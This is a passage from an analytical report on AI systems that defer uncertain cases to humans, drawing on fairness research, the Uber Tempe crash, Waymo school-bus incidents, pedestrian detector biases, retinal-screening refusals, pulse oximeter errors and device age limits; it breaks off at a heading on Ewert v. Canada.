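Cresswell and colleagues recommend making the sets similar in size across groups instead. *Beyond Procedure* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) supports this with a larger comparison of five conformal methods on four tasks, using language models in place of human participants. Smaller gaps in set size were associated with more equal benefits, while smaller gaps in coverage were associated with less equal ones. The language-model results matched the human data on which kind of cutoff was less fair but not on how unfair it was, so they are better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size. On the voice task, for example, the benefit ratio with separate cutoffs was 1.79 for the language model and 1.28 for people.

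Equalizing set size is risky where a missed answer can be fatal. Keeping a harder group's sets short can leave out the true answer more often, as the 11.4-point gap for photographs shows. Participants in the experiments had to choose one answer, and every mistake counted the same. A doctor can instead order a test for a dangerous disease on the list, so a long list is more useful in practice than it was in these tasks. The experiments also included single-answer sets, which earlier work by the same research group had found the most helpful. A deferral system that decides those cases itself would leave reviewers with the longer lists.

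### Who bears the burden of deferral

*Unequal Uncertainty* argues that abstention sorts people into two tracks, because the human decision-maker sees the model's prediction only when the model is confident. If the model has poorer data on a group, decision-makers assess more of that group's members without a prediction. A loan applicant from that group may then wait longer than an equally creditworthy applicant from another, and the result may depend more on which loan officer reads the file. The paper warns of a similar pattern for women and racial minorities when judges use predictions of reoffending.

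Under the UK's Equality Act, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The paper argues that abstention may fail this test because less harmful options exist, including recalibrating the model and setting different thresholds for different groups. It looks most closely at "selective friction", in which the decision-maker always sees the prediction, with a yellow flag when the model is uncertain. Everyone then goes through the same process, and the decision-maker can still use the information in uncertain predictions.

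The paper supports selective friction on legal grounds but leaves open whether it would improve decisions. A flag could prompt a lender to reject someone the model had approved with low confidence. The paper cites research in which most human overrides of an algorithm were no better than random or favored already advantaged groups. The clinicians' results are another reason for caution, because seeing wrong predictions reduced their diagnostic accuracy from 66% to 56%. But those predictions carried no warning, and a flag might have limited the drop.

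There is also a good case that human review benefits the people who get it. UK data protection law gives people the right to human intervention in significant decisions made solely by a machine, and *Unequal Uncertainty* does not argue that automated decisions are better. Its examples also differ from medicine, where a doctor can often examine the patient. A loan officer cannot find out today whether an applicant will default next year.

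How much deferral helps depends on what would happen without it. If the model would otherwise decide alone, each of its wrong predictions becomes a wrong decision. In a set of cases where about 89% of the model's predictions were wrong, clinicians who were told that the model had deferred still got 64% of the diagnoses right. Review by a fallible human is then a large improvement for people whom the model misjudges.

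The benefit is smaller if a clinician would decide anyway and deferral only hides the model's prediction. Jabbour and colleagues' diagnosis figures allow a rough estimate. Hiding predictions that were mostly wrong raised accuracy by 8 points. Where the model was right, seeing its prediction raised accuracy from 80% to 85%, so hiding a correct prediction may lower accuracy by about 5 points. On these figures, hiding predictions raises accuracy for a group only if more than about 38% (5/13) of the hidden predictions are wrong. If the model is often uncertain about a group but usually right, the share of wrong predictions could be lower than that, and the group's members would get slower and less accurate diagnoses.

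That estimate counts a missed disease and a false alarm equally. If only missed diseases matter, the figures show no advantage in hiding predictions. Clinicians missed 46% of diseases when the mostly wrong predictions were hidden and 44% when they were shown. Where the model was right, they missed 27% without AI and 17% with its predictions, but that difference was not statistically significant.

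People whose cases the model never defers may be worse off than those who wait for a review. *Unequal Uncertainty* warns that decision-makers may approve confident predictions without checking them. UK law could encourage this. Its safeguards for solely automated decisions don't apply to decisions with "meaningful human involvement", so firms have a reason to add a reviewer who just signs off. A person who is supposed to be supervising may also not be paying attention, like the safety driver in the test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Selective friction doesn't protect people from unchecked confident predictions, because it flags only uncertain ones.

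## Road crashes and pedestrian detection

A car approaching a pedestrian has only a few seconds to respond. The theory of asking for help assumes that a helper answers before any harm occurs, but in traffic there is rarely time to ask. An uncertain car has to slow down or stop instead, and it does so only if its designers built it to.

### A wheelchair that moves backwards

The 2015 wheelchair test that Treviranus describes in *We Count* used models that guide automated vehicles through intersections. All of them failed, and the developers told her to come back once the models had been trained on more examples of people in wheelchairs. The models were more confident in the retest, which she attributes to their having learned from the new data that "people in wheelchairs move forward".

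More data can have this effect when nearly all of it comes from typical users. Suppose that one wheelchair user in 5,000 travels backwards, and that a car drives on only if its model estimates at least a 99% chance that a wheelchair is moving forward. Suppose also that the model uses a simple method for limited samples, which adds one imaginary user moving forward and one moving backwards to the real data. If the model is trained on 20 wheelchair users, all moving forward, its estimate is 21 in 22, or about 95%, and the car slows. If it is trained on 2,000, all moving forward, its estimate is 2,001 in 2,002, or 99.95%, and the car drives on.

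The second model is better by most measures. Its estimate is closer to the true rate among wheelchair users, and it no longer slows needlessly for the other 4,999. But the first model's uncertainty protected the one person who moves backwards, and the extra data removed that protection. A separate cutoff for wheelchair users might not help her, because she is just as unusual within that group. Treviranus argues that people with disabilities share no feature in the data except their distance from the average, so methods that compare groups can miss them.

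Developers may also discard the cases that would have corrected the model. In *Start your machine learning engines and race to the edge!*, Treviranus (2017) points out that analysts often "clean" data by removing outliers, and that people with disabilities are often the outliers. In an early experiment, which she calls the "lawnmower of justice", her team instead removed some of the most typical cases so that the rest would have more influence on the model. In the example above, cutting the 2,000 cases back to 20 would make the model uncertain again. It would also make the car slow down for every wheelchair user, and the car would still have to track this one to determine which way she was going.

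The evidence from the wheelchair test is Treviranus's personal account of unpublished tests. In the talk, she does not name the models, say what information they received or give their confidence scores. In her 2017 article, she describes a friend named Adam, who has cerebral palsy and pushes himself backwards with his feet. She predicts that machines will misunderstand him but mentions no test, although the test she describes in the talk had taken place two years before the article. She may have had two such friends, or changed some details to protect one friend's privacy.

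Moura (2022), in *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in Autonomous Vehicles*, calls the test "anecdotal evidence" and adds that the system failed to recognize the friend as a person. The talk does not mention this recognition failure, which would be different from recognizing her and expecting her to move forward. The account is therefore more useful as an example of how a model can fail than as evidence of how often models fail. In a documented fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, a car predicted a person's path from what is typical.

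### The death in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked across a road pushing a bicycle. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the impact. The table uses the timeline from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

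| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the software classified her as | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately nowhere and along the next lane |
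| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and the typical goal of its class. A vehicle in a lane, for example, would normally continue along that lane. But whenever the software changed Herzberg's class, it discarded her previous positions. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Its designers had not given pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk, so even if the software had classified her as one, it would have had to keep that classification long enough to measure her movement before it could predict her path.

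The changing classes were a visible sign of uncertainty, much like disagreement among several models. The software had a class for objects it could not identify, but it treated these objects as stationary and did not count them as obstacles unless they were directly in the car's path. Each change of class also erased the evidence that Herzberg was moving toward the car's lane, so uncertainty made the car less cautious. The car slowed slightly before it detected an emergency, but only because its route included a right turn at the next intersection.

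The car was about 72 meters from Herzberg when its software began to alternate between classes for her, 3.8 seconds before impact. Braking half as hard as the software allowed would have stopped the car in about 64 meters, ignoring any delay in the brakes. A rule that slowed the car whenever an object's class kept changing could therefore have saved her. The amount of needless braking under such a rule would depend on how often the classes alternate for harmless objects.

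The software detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding a collision required harder braking than it allowed. It then delayed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard and the human operator could take over. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could otherwise cause extreme maneuvers. If the maximum allowed braking would prevent the collision, the software was designed to apply it after the delay. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

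Uber designed its system to defer emergencies to the operator without alerting her. She looked down toward her phone 6 seconds before impact, looked up about 1 second before impact, and started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber's poor management of safety risks and weak oversight of operators, and listed Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs as a further factor.

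The designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk in the software, although such crossings were familiar. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely saw people cross this way. The operators' training also included practice with moving dummies.

Uber had also disabled the car's standard Volvo emergency braking, partly because Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its system would have avoided a collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. It would have started braking only 1.4 seconds before impact, but this would usually have slowed the car enough for her to walk clear.

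After the crash, Uber changed its own software in three ways:

- It keeps an object's previous positions when the class changes.
- It allows for pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks.
- It brakes immediately in an emergency, even if it can only make the impact less severe.

In Uber's simulation of the crash, the redesigned software recognized Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, at a distance of about 88 meters. It began braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision.

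Uber had changed the software in response to this crash, so the simulation is weak evidence of how it would handle other unusual pedestrians. Allowing for people who cross outside crosswalks protects only those people. If the software keeps an object's previous positions, it can follow a person's actual movement even when it has misclassified her, which could protect many others, including someone who travels backwards in a wheelchair.

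### Pedestrians that detectors miss

Software can respond to doubt about a pedestrian only if it has detected something. A pedestrian detector draws a box around each person it finds in an image and gives the box a confidence score. Designers usually set the detector to discard boxes that score below a threshold, so the car may carry on as if nobody were there. A deferral system would instead send a low-confidence case to a human.

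In *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023), Li, Chen and colleagues tested eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images. On average, the detectors missed 43.89% of children and 23.75% of adults. The two best detectors missed about 5% of adults but 26% of children. Children made up only 3% of the people whose age the researchers labeled, so these errors hardly affect a detector's overall score. At night, the detectors missed an average of 63% of children, although few children appeared in the night images.

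Li and colleagues suggest that detectors miss children because children take up less of the image. Extra training images may not make up for the missing detail, but driving more slowly can help. A slower car needs less distance to stop, so it can get closer and capture a child in more detail before it has to brake.

The study attracted wide attention for a result on skin tone that later changed. An early version reported that detectors missed people with darker skin more often, by 7.52 percentage points. In the later version, the gap was 0.44 points in the other direction and was not statistically significant. Three of the four general-purpose detectors missed people with lighter skin significantly more often, by 2 to 4 points, while none of the four designed for pedestrians showed a significant difference. Only one of the image collections had enough variety for this comparison.

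These results are now mostly of historical interest because the detectors are several years old and use only camera images. Driverless cars often combine cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers.

In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) examined how posture and visibility affect pedestrian detection. They tested eight detectors, some of them newer, on about 195,000 pedestrians in 31 European cities. The table shows how the confidence threshold affected three of the detectors. The last three columns give differences in miss rates, in percentage points.

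| Detector and threshold | All pedestrians missed | Left ankle hidden, compared with visible | Legs together, compared with apart or bent | Seen from the side, compared with from behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN, 0 | 1.2% | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Cascade R-CNN, 0.75 | 10.8% | 11.9 | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| F2DNet, 0 | 3.6% | 3.5 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| F2DNet, 0.75 | 39.5% | 36.7 | 10.8 | 7.7 |
| YOLOv12-X, 0 | 5.5% | 12.4 | 4.6 | 0.7 |
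| YOLOv12-X, 0.75 | 51.3% | 38.7 | 15.7 | 6.6 |

A higher threshold made the detectors miss more people overall and widened every gap in the table. The gaps matter for safety because people seen from the side are often crossing the road, and people whose legs are hidden may be stepping out from behind a parked car. The gaps remained among people who appeared large in the image, so apparent size does not explain them.

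Rarity does not always explain which people the detectors miss. They missed people with straight arms more often than people with bent arms, even though people with straight arms were three times as common in the images. Neither study measured how well the detectors found wheelchair users.

The results also suggest a way to use low-confidence detections. Cascade R-CNN missed 1.2% of pedestrians when it kept every box and 10.8% with a confidence threshold of 0.75. The higher threshold had therefore removed a box around about nine in ten of the people it missed. A car could slow down for a low-confidence box in or near its path and brake hard only for a confident one. It would also slow for some shadows and signs, because keeping every box means keeping many false ones.

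### Slowing, stopping and calling remote staff

Some driverless taxis can stop and send a question to a remote assistant. A Waymo car did this in Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026, according to preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

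The car had deferred correctly, but the human gave the wrong answer to a question that most drivers could answer. There was no crash, and five other vehicles also passed the bus. A wrong "no" could have killed a child, while a wrong "yes" would have delayed the car briefly, so a single "no" is weak grounds for driving on, especially if the car's cameras can still see an extended stop arm. School Bus Fleet, a trade publication, reports that a US Senate investigation has raised concerns about how driverless-car companies use remote assistants.

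Waymo's cars had illegally passed school buses before. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company found a software fault that could make a car slow or stop for a school bus and then drive on. Waymo updated the software in November 2025 and said it believed its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers. Safety researcher Phil Koopman disagrees in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, where he roughly estimates that the cars' record was perhaps ten times worse than human drivers'.

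The update does not seem to have solved the problem. In November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, began reviewing whether the update was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the review covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the known violations happened after the update. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing.

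These school bus violations show that a car can detect a hazard and stop, then drive on before the hazard has passed. They are not evidence about people outside the training population, because school buses and the children who use them are familiar sights, but someone the software does not recognize would face the same danger.

In an emergency, there may be no time to ask anyone. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California, during student drop-off. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes how she got out of a car in a line of traffic and hurried across the road. The Waymo car was traveling at 17 mph and braked before it hit her. She had minor injuries, and a remote assistant called 911 after the collision.

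McGraw Hill's *Child Hit by Waymo Self-Driving Car* (2026), which summarizes a magazine article, reports an impact speed of less than 6 mph. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so the braking that slowed the car from 17 to 6 mph would have stopped a car going 15 mph in the same distance. The speed limit was 25 mph at the crash site but 15 mph about 40 feet earlier.

NHTSA (2026) is investigating whether the car showed "appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, with children and double-parked cars nearby. A car that slows in such places gives everyone more time, including people its software fails to recognize or misjudges with high confidence, because the slowing does not depend on a prediction about any one person. But designers have to know which places call for caution, and an unusual pedestrian can appear on any road.

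Slowing can also cause harm. *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026) reports that sudden braking and unpredictable maneuvers have injured test drivers in cars from Waymo and its competitor Zoox, and that some needed months off work. Sudden stops can also lead to rear-end collisions. The NTSB counted 37 crashes and other incidents involving Uber's test cars while they were driving themselves before the Tempe crash. In 25 of these, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, but the count does not show how many followed unnecessary braking. Slowing gently at the first sign of doubt reduces both risks, because the car is then less likely to need an emergency stop.

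## Medical devices in use: refused images and unflagged sensor errors

Medical devices often have time to defer to a doctor, because a patient who needs an eye exam can usually wait a few weeks, whereas a self-driving car has only seconds to respond when it is uncertain. Clinic records show what happens to patients when devices defer. Software that screens eye photographs gives no result when a photograph is poor, so the staff know it has abstained. But a pulse oximeter, the finger clip that estimates blood oxygen, can display an ordinary number when its estimate is wrong.

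### Refused photographs in Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy is retinal damage from diabetes that can lead to blindness if doctors don't catch it early. Thailand aims to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year, but it has about 200 retina specialists for 4.5 million patients. Nurses used to photograph patients' eyes and send the images to a specialist, and the result could take 10 weeks. Google's software could give a result in under 10 minutes.

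Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that tried the software. It was designed to reject images below a set quality, and it rejected more than a fifth of the nurses' images, according to *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* in MIT Technology Review. The model had learned from high-quality scans, but the nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light.

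Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated because they believed some of the rejected images showed healthy eyes, and they lost time trying to retake or edit them.

Refusals on this scale could overwhelm the specialists. If Thailand met its target and a fifth of patients were refused, the software would send about 540,000 people a year to 200 specialists, or 2,700 each. The real number could be higher or lower, because the reported share is of images, not patients.

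*Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes how the team changed the procedure. Eye specialists began to review each refused image alongside the patient's medical records. The software still deferred to a human, but patients traveled only if the specialist thought it necessary.

Specialists who review images also make mistakes. In a later study of 7,651 Thai patients, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), retina specialists checked every image. They caught 84.8% of sight-threatening cases, while the software caught 91.4%.

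### Which patients the software refuses

*Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) examined a random sample of 4,537 patients, one image each, after Google's system had screened more than 600,000 people in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. The software refused 947 of the images (20.9%), while ophthalmologists found 596 (13.1%) unreadable. The ophthalmologists could therefore read at least 351 (37%) of the refused images. Remote review by a specialist, as in Thailand, might have spared some of those patients a trip.

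The software refused 32.5% of images from patients over 60 and 14.9% from younger ones. Brant and colleagues suspect clouding inside the eye and pupils that did not open wide enough, but the study did not record the causes.

Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, recorded results and refusals for 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital. IDx-DR has US approval to detect diabetic retinopathy without a doctor. It gave a result for 63.4% of patients and refused the images of 26.1%, and staff could not obtain images of the other 10.5%. It refused the images of 61% of the 18 patients with a cataract clouding the right eye. Only 32% of patients whose narrower pupil measured less than 3 mm got a result. The average age was 46 for patients with a result and 61 for those the software refused.

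Staff got no images for 37% of the 63 patients with severe retinopathy in the left eye, compared with 10.5% of all patients. IDx-DR detected 94.4% of severe cases, but only among patients with usable images, so that figure leaves out many of those who most needed a diagnosis. At this hospital, an ophthalmologist examined nearly everyone two days later. A clinic without an ophthalmologist would have had to send patients without usable images elsewhere.

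The refusal rate also depended on the staff and the rules they followed. Hunfeld and colleagues did not let staff widen pupils with eye drops or retake images after a refusal, though either step would probably have reduced refusals. A medical student's refusal rate fell from 46.9% on the first day to zero on the fourth, then rose to 18.8% after a break of more than six months.

Some refusals result from a patient's anatomy rather than from image quality. *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* reports that IDx-DR requires two images of each eye, which is a problem for patients who have only one eye. A competing product, RetCAD, can analyze a single eye. The refusal protects a one-eyed patient from an unreliable answer, but it results from the designers' avoidable assumption that every patient has two eyes.

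A check on image quality does not protect patients who differ from those in the training data, because a sharp photograph passes whoever the patient is. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes software trained on images from a Chinese population and used in Australia, where it gave false alarms to a larger share of healthy Aboriginal patients than of other healthy patients. In tests on stored images, detectors also often missed an unfamiliar disease in an otherwise normal picture.

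### Software that accepts almost every image

A low refusal rate can be a sign that a device is grading unreadable images. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) tested a different product at a health center in Punjab, India. The product refused to grade 4 of 686 eyes, while human graders found 50 unreadable.

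| Place | Share the software refused | Patients it refused most or least |
|---|---|---|
| Tamil Nadu, India | 20.9% of images | More than twice as often over age 60 |
| Karlsburg, Germany | 26.1% of patients | Most often those with cataracts or small pupils |
| Punjab, India | 0.6% of eyes | None of the 21 unreadable eyes with cataracts |

The Punjab software gave a result for 46 of the 50 eyes that the graders could not read, including all 21 with cataracts. In Germany, a cataract usually led to a visible refusal, but the Punjab results looked like any others, so a clinic without human graders would not have known that anything was wrong with the images. The study does not show how many of the 46 results were wrong, because the graders had only the same images to judge them by.

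### Patients who never return

Refusing an image helps a patient only if someone examines her afterwards. In Punjab, the program referred 64 people to an eye doctor and tried to phone them a month later. It reached 28, and only 9 of them had gone. The most common reason for not going was the harvest. Five people had gone to facilities that did not offer eye care.

*Factors associated with loss to follow-up after point-of-care diabetic retinopathy examination* (Bonilla-Escobar, Atta and colleagues, 2026) followed a larger program in Pennsylvania, where ophthalmologists read the images. Of the 3,121 exams that resulted in advice to see an eye doctor, 32.3% led to a recorded visit within six months. The paper's counts also give separate rates for different results.

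| Result of the exam | Exams | Followed by a visit |
|---|---|---|
| No readable image | 418 | 28% |
| Readable, with signs of sight-threatening retinopathy | 664 | 38% |
| Readable, with milder or no retinopathy but another reason for follow-up | 2,039 | 31% |

These rates may be too low, because the researchers could not count visits to outside doctors that never reached the patient's record. They still allow a rough comparison between refusing an unreadable image and forcing the software to interpret it. If sick patients with unreadable images see a doctor as often as others in that group, referring the whole group gets 28% of the sick ones to a doctor. If the software had to interpret the images instead, 38% of the patients it flagged would see a doctor, so it would have to flag about three-quarters of the sick patients (28/38) to do as well as referral. Referral would also send many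 healthy people to a doctor, some of whom the software could spare the visit.

The risk from delay is small compared with the risk of never returning. Brant and colleagues report that half of untreated eyes with a severe form of the disease go blind within five years. If the risk is constant over that time, about 3% of those eyes would go blind during a 10-week wait, while each affected eye of a patient who never returns has a 50% chance of going blind within five years. Counting only waiting time therefore misses most of the harm from deferral.

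Patients are more likely to go for further examination when it is close by. *From Algorithm to Care* cites a glaucoma screening program without AI in Odisha, India. Of the people referred from its community screenings, 58% went for further examination, compared with 96% of those referred within its main hospital. The groups may have differed in other ways, but the gap suggests that offering a second test at the same site on the same day could keep many patients from missing it. The paper also recommends a separate route to care for patients whose cataracts block the camera, since a cataract is a reason to see a doctor.

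Immediate advice may also make patients more likely to attend a referral appointment. Yuan and Lee (2022), in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, wrote that the later Thai study had implied but not proved this. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a randomized trial in Rwanda that tested it. Of the patients who needed a referral, 51.5% went if they got the software's result immediately and 39.6% went if they got advice later, after a human had read the images. A patient whose image the software refuses gets no diagnosis to act on, so she may not benefit in the same way.

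Tests on stored images usually reveal none of this. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* cites a review in which nearly 31 studies left unreadable images out of their results. Such studies cannot show how often poor lighting, an untrained photographer or a cataract prevents an answer, or whether a farmer will travel during the harvest.

Field records also miss some patients. Raumviboonsuk and colleagues excluded people whose eyes staff could not photograph, and people whom a device's label rules out by age or diagnosis may never reach the camera. If a refused patient does not return, nobody learns whether she had the disease. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* shows how large this gap can be. Of 3,567 people with unreadable images at their first screening, 61.6% had no retinopathy at their next one,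 10.0% had it, and 28.4% again had unreadable images.

### Normal readings that hide low oxygen

A pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen by shining light through a finger, and doctors use its reading to decide who needs extra oxygen. An arterial blood test is more accurate, but it requires a needle and shows the oxygen level at only one moment.

The table shows how often oximeters missed a low oxygen level in US hospital records that pair an oximeter reading with a blood test taken within 10 minutes of it. It gives the share of oximeter readings between 92% and 96% for which the blood test found a level below 88%.

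| Hospitals | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan, January to July 2020 | 11.7% (88 of 749 readings) | 3.6% (99 of 2,778) |
| Intensive care units in 178 hospitals, 2014–2015 | 17.0% (160 of 939) | 6.2% (546 of 8,795) |

Hidden low oxygen was about three times as common in Black patients. Differences in age, sex and the severity of circulation problems explained almost none of the gap in Michigan. An NEJM Journal Watch summary describes a later study of more than 26,000 hospital patients that also found more hidden low oxygen in Black patients after adjusting for other factors.

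In a later comparison, patients with hidden low oxygen seemed about as ill as other patients at the time of the blood test, but went on to have more organ problems and were more likely to die in the hospital. A reassuring reading may have delayed their treatment, but the comparison cannot prove this because they may already have been sicker in ways the severity score did not capture.

### Why the model's confidence does not fall

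Suppose a model recommends which patients need more oxygen. Two patients have identical records, including an oximeter reading of 94%, but one's true oxygen level is 94% and the other's is 86%. No confidence threshold or OOD detector can tell them apart, and a reading of 94% is too ordinary to trigger a deferral for both. Even if the model defers, a doctor who relies on the same reading may make the same mistake.

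*Refined Exclusion in Medical AI* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a biased measurement can also be a model's training label, the outcome it predicts or the standard that researchers test it against. If a test dataset records the oximeter's 94% as the true level, a model that predicts 94% for a patient whose actual level is 86% is scored as exactly right. The model can then appear accurate and well calibrated for Black patients, even in a test that reports their results separately.

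Researchers can avoid this by using blood tests as the standard, but the model still needs information that distinguishes the patients at risk. In the Michigan data, 187 of the 3,527 oximeter readings, or 5.3%, missed a low oxygen level. A model trained to predict the blood test result from the oximeter reading alone might estimate a risk of about 5.3% for everyone in this range. That estimate would be correct on average but less than half the true rate for Black patients.

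If the hospital ordered a blood test whenever the estimated risk exceeded 10%, this model would prompt no tests. A model that also used the patient's race would prompt 749 tests and find the 88 hidden cases among Black patients, but it would miss the 99 among White patients. Lowering the limit to 3% would find all 187 cases but require a blood test for all 3,527 readings. The hospital would be deferring because it knew about the sensor's weakness, which was discovered only by comparing the sensor with a second instrument.

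Race is also a crude substitute for skin tone, and it is unclear whether the error stays the same from one reading to the next in the same patient. A hospital therefore can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from some patients' readings. The records include only patients whose doctors ordered a blood test, so they can't show how often oximeters miss low oxygen in people who seemed well enough not to need one.

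### What regulators have done

According to Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*, researchers first reported problems with oximeters in people with darker skin nearly 40 years ago. In 2013, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended, but did not require, that manufacturers test the devices on people with a range of skin tones. Sleep Review, a trade magazine, reports that only 25% of the FDA's clearance summaries for oximeters since 2016 contained any of 17 terms related to race, ethnicity or skin color.

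In January 2025, the FDA issued draft recommendations, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that the FDA asks manufacturers to include more people in their studies and to assess skin tone both by eye, using a standard color scale, and with an objective method. Manufacturers that show comparable performance across skin tones could say so on the label. The FDA expects some existing oximeters to meet the new criteria without major changes, and plans to review their updated labels within 30 days.

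The recommendations are not binding, and the FDA does not appear to have finalized them by December 2026. They cover the evidence manufacturers submit for their devices, so they would not correct readings already stored in hospital records, which developers can still use to train and test new models.

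## Rules that exclude people from automated decisions in advance

A hospital that knows about the oximeter's errors can decide in advance whom its software should not assess, even though the errors don't show up in any confidence score. The operator of any model can do the same by checking which kinds of people the validation data covered and sending everyone else to a human before the model gives an answer. This rule works whatever the model's confidence score would have been, even for a group with no data, as long as staff can tell who belongs to the group.

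### Limits in medical device authorizations

When the FDA authorizes a medical device, the "indications for use" state the device's purpose and often which patients it is for. University of Iowa Research Park (2018) reports that IDx-DR, the eye-screening software used in the German study, is for adults aged 22 or older who have diabetes and no previous diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy. According to UPI (2018), the FDA said IDx-DR should not be used to screen patients who have blurred vision or floaters, or who have had laser treatment, surgery or injections in the eye. It is also not recommended for pregnant patients.

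An Apple Watch feature that looks for signs of high blood pressure has similar limits. Apple (2025) says it is not for people under 22, people already diagnosed with hypertension, or people who are pregnant. According to the US indications, as published by Innolitics, a user who gets no notification may still have hypertension. Japan's regulator, PMDA, set the same limits on age and diagnosis.

These exclusions probably have different reasons. A patient with floaters needs an eye doctor whatever the software finds. Pregnancy can change what counts as a good result. For example, doctors aim for a narrower range of blood sugar during pregnancy. The age limit matches the definition used by the FDA's device center, which counts everyone under 22 as a pediatric patient (Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues, 2026, *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*). A 21-year-old's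 eyes are much like a 23-year-old's, so the age limit probably excludes some people whom the software would assess correctly, but a nurse can apply it by asking for a date of birth.

A rule that lists the people a device may be used for gives more protection than one that lists the people it may not be used for, because it also excludes people nobody thought of. But a rule that allows use for "adults with diabetes" still includes a diabetic adult who also has a rare eye disease that was missing from the validation data.

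### Missing data on children

Many FDA authorizations of AI devices set no age limit. Zapotoczny and colleagues examined the 952 AI devices in the FDA's database as of November 2024. Of the 948 devices with a statement of intended use, 565 (60%) had one that did not mention age. Only 42 devices had indications that specifically covered people under 18, and five of these were exclusively for children. Another 102 were for "all ages" or for adults and children in general, and none had a registered trial listed that could show whether the manufacturer had tested the device on children. US labeling rules for devices, unlike those for drugs, contain no instructions on age.

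Even a label that includes children does not show that anyone tested the device on them. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* gives figures for 149 AI devices whose labels covered children in 2024.

| Data used to validate the device | Devices |
|---|---|
| Included children | 28 (19%) |
| Adults only | 22 (15%) |
| No information | 99 (66%) |

This total is much higher than 42, probably because it includes devices labeled for all ages. Boston Children's Hospital's *AI-enabled medical devices are burgeoning, but many haven’t been tested in children* says that only one in five devices approved for children used data from children. The real share could be higher, because this information was missing for two-thirds of the devices. A clinic that wants to exclude patients a device wasn't tested on can't tell which of those devices used data from children.

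Some models built for adults do badly on children. *Beyond the Label* (2026), a review of pediatric imaging from Baylor College of Medicine, describes an algorithm for assessing thyroid lumps that had a specificity of 36% in children, so it wrongly flagged about 64% of those without the disease. The review also cites a 2022 warning from US radiologists that triage tools trained on adults could give important findings in children too low a priority and delay their care.

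Scope limits protect children only if clinics follow them. *Artificial intelligence in paediatric neuroradiology* identifies use outside the label as a risk but gives no figure for how common it is. Doctors have a reason to use a device outside its label when nothing else is available. *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*, which tested an adult tool on children, notes that the FDA had not authorized any product specifically for detecting disease on children's chest X-rays. If a device's label doesn't mention age, a doctor can use the device on a child without breaking any stated limit.

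### *Ewert v. Canada*

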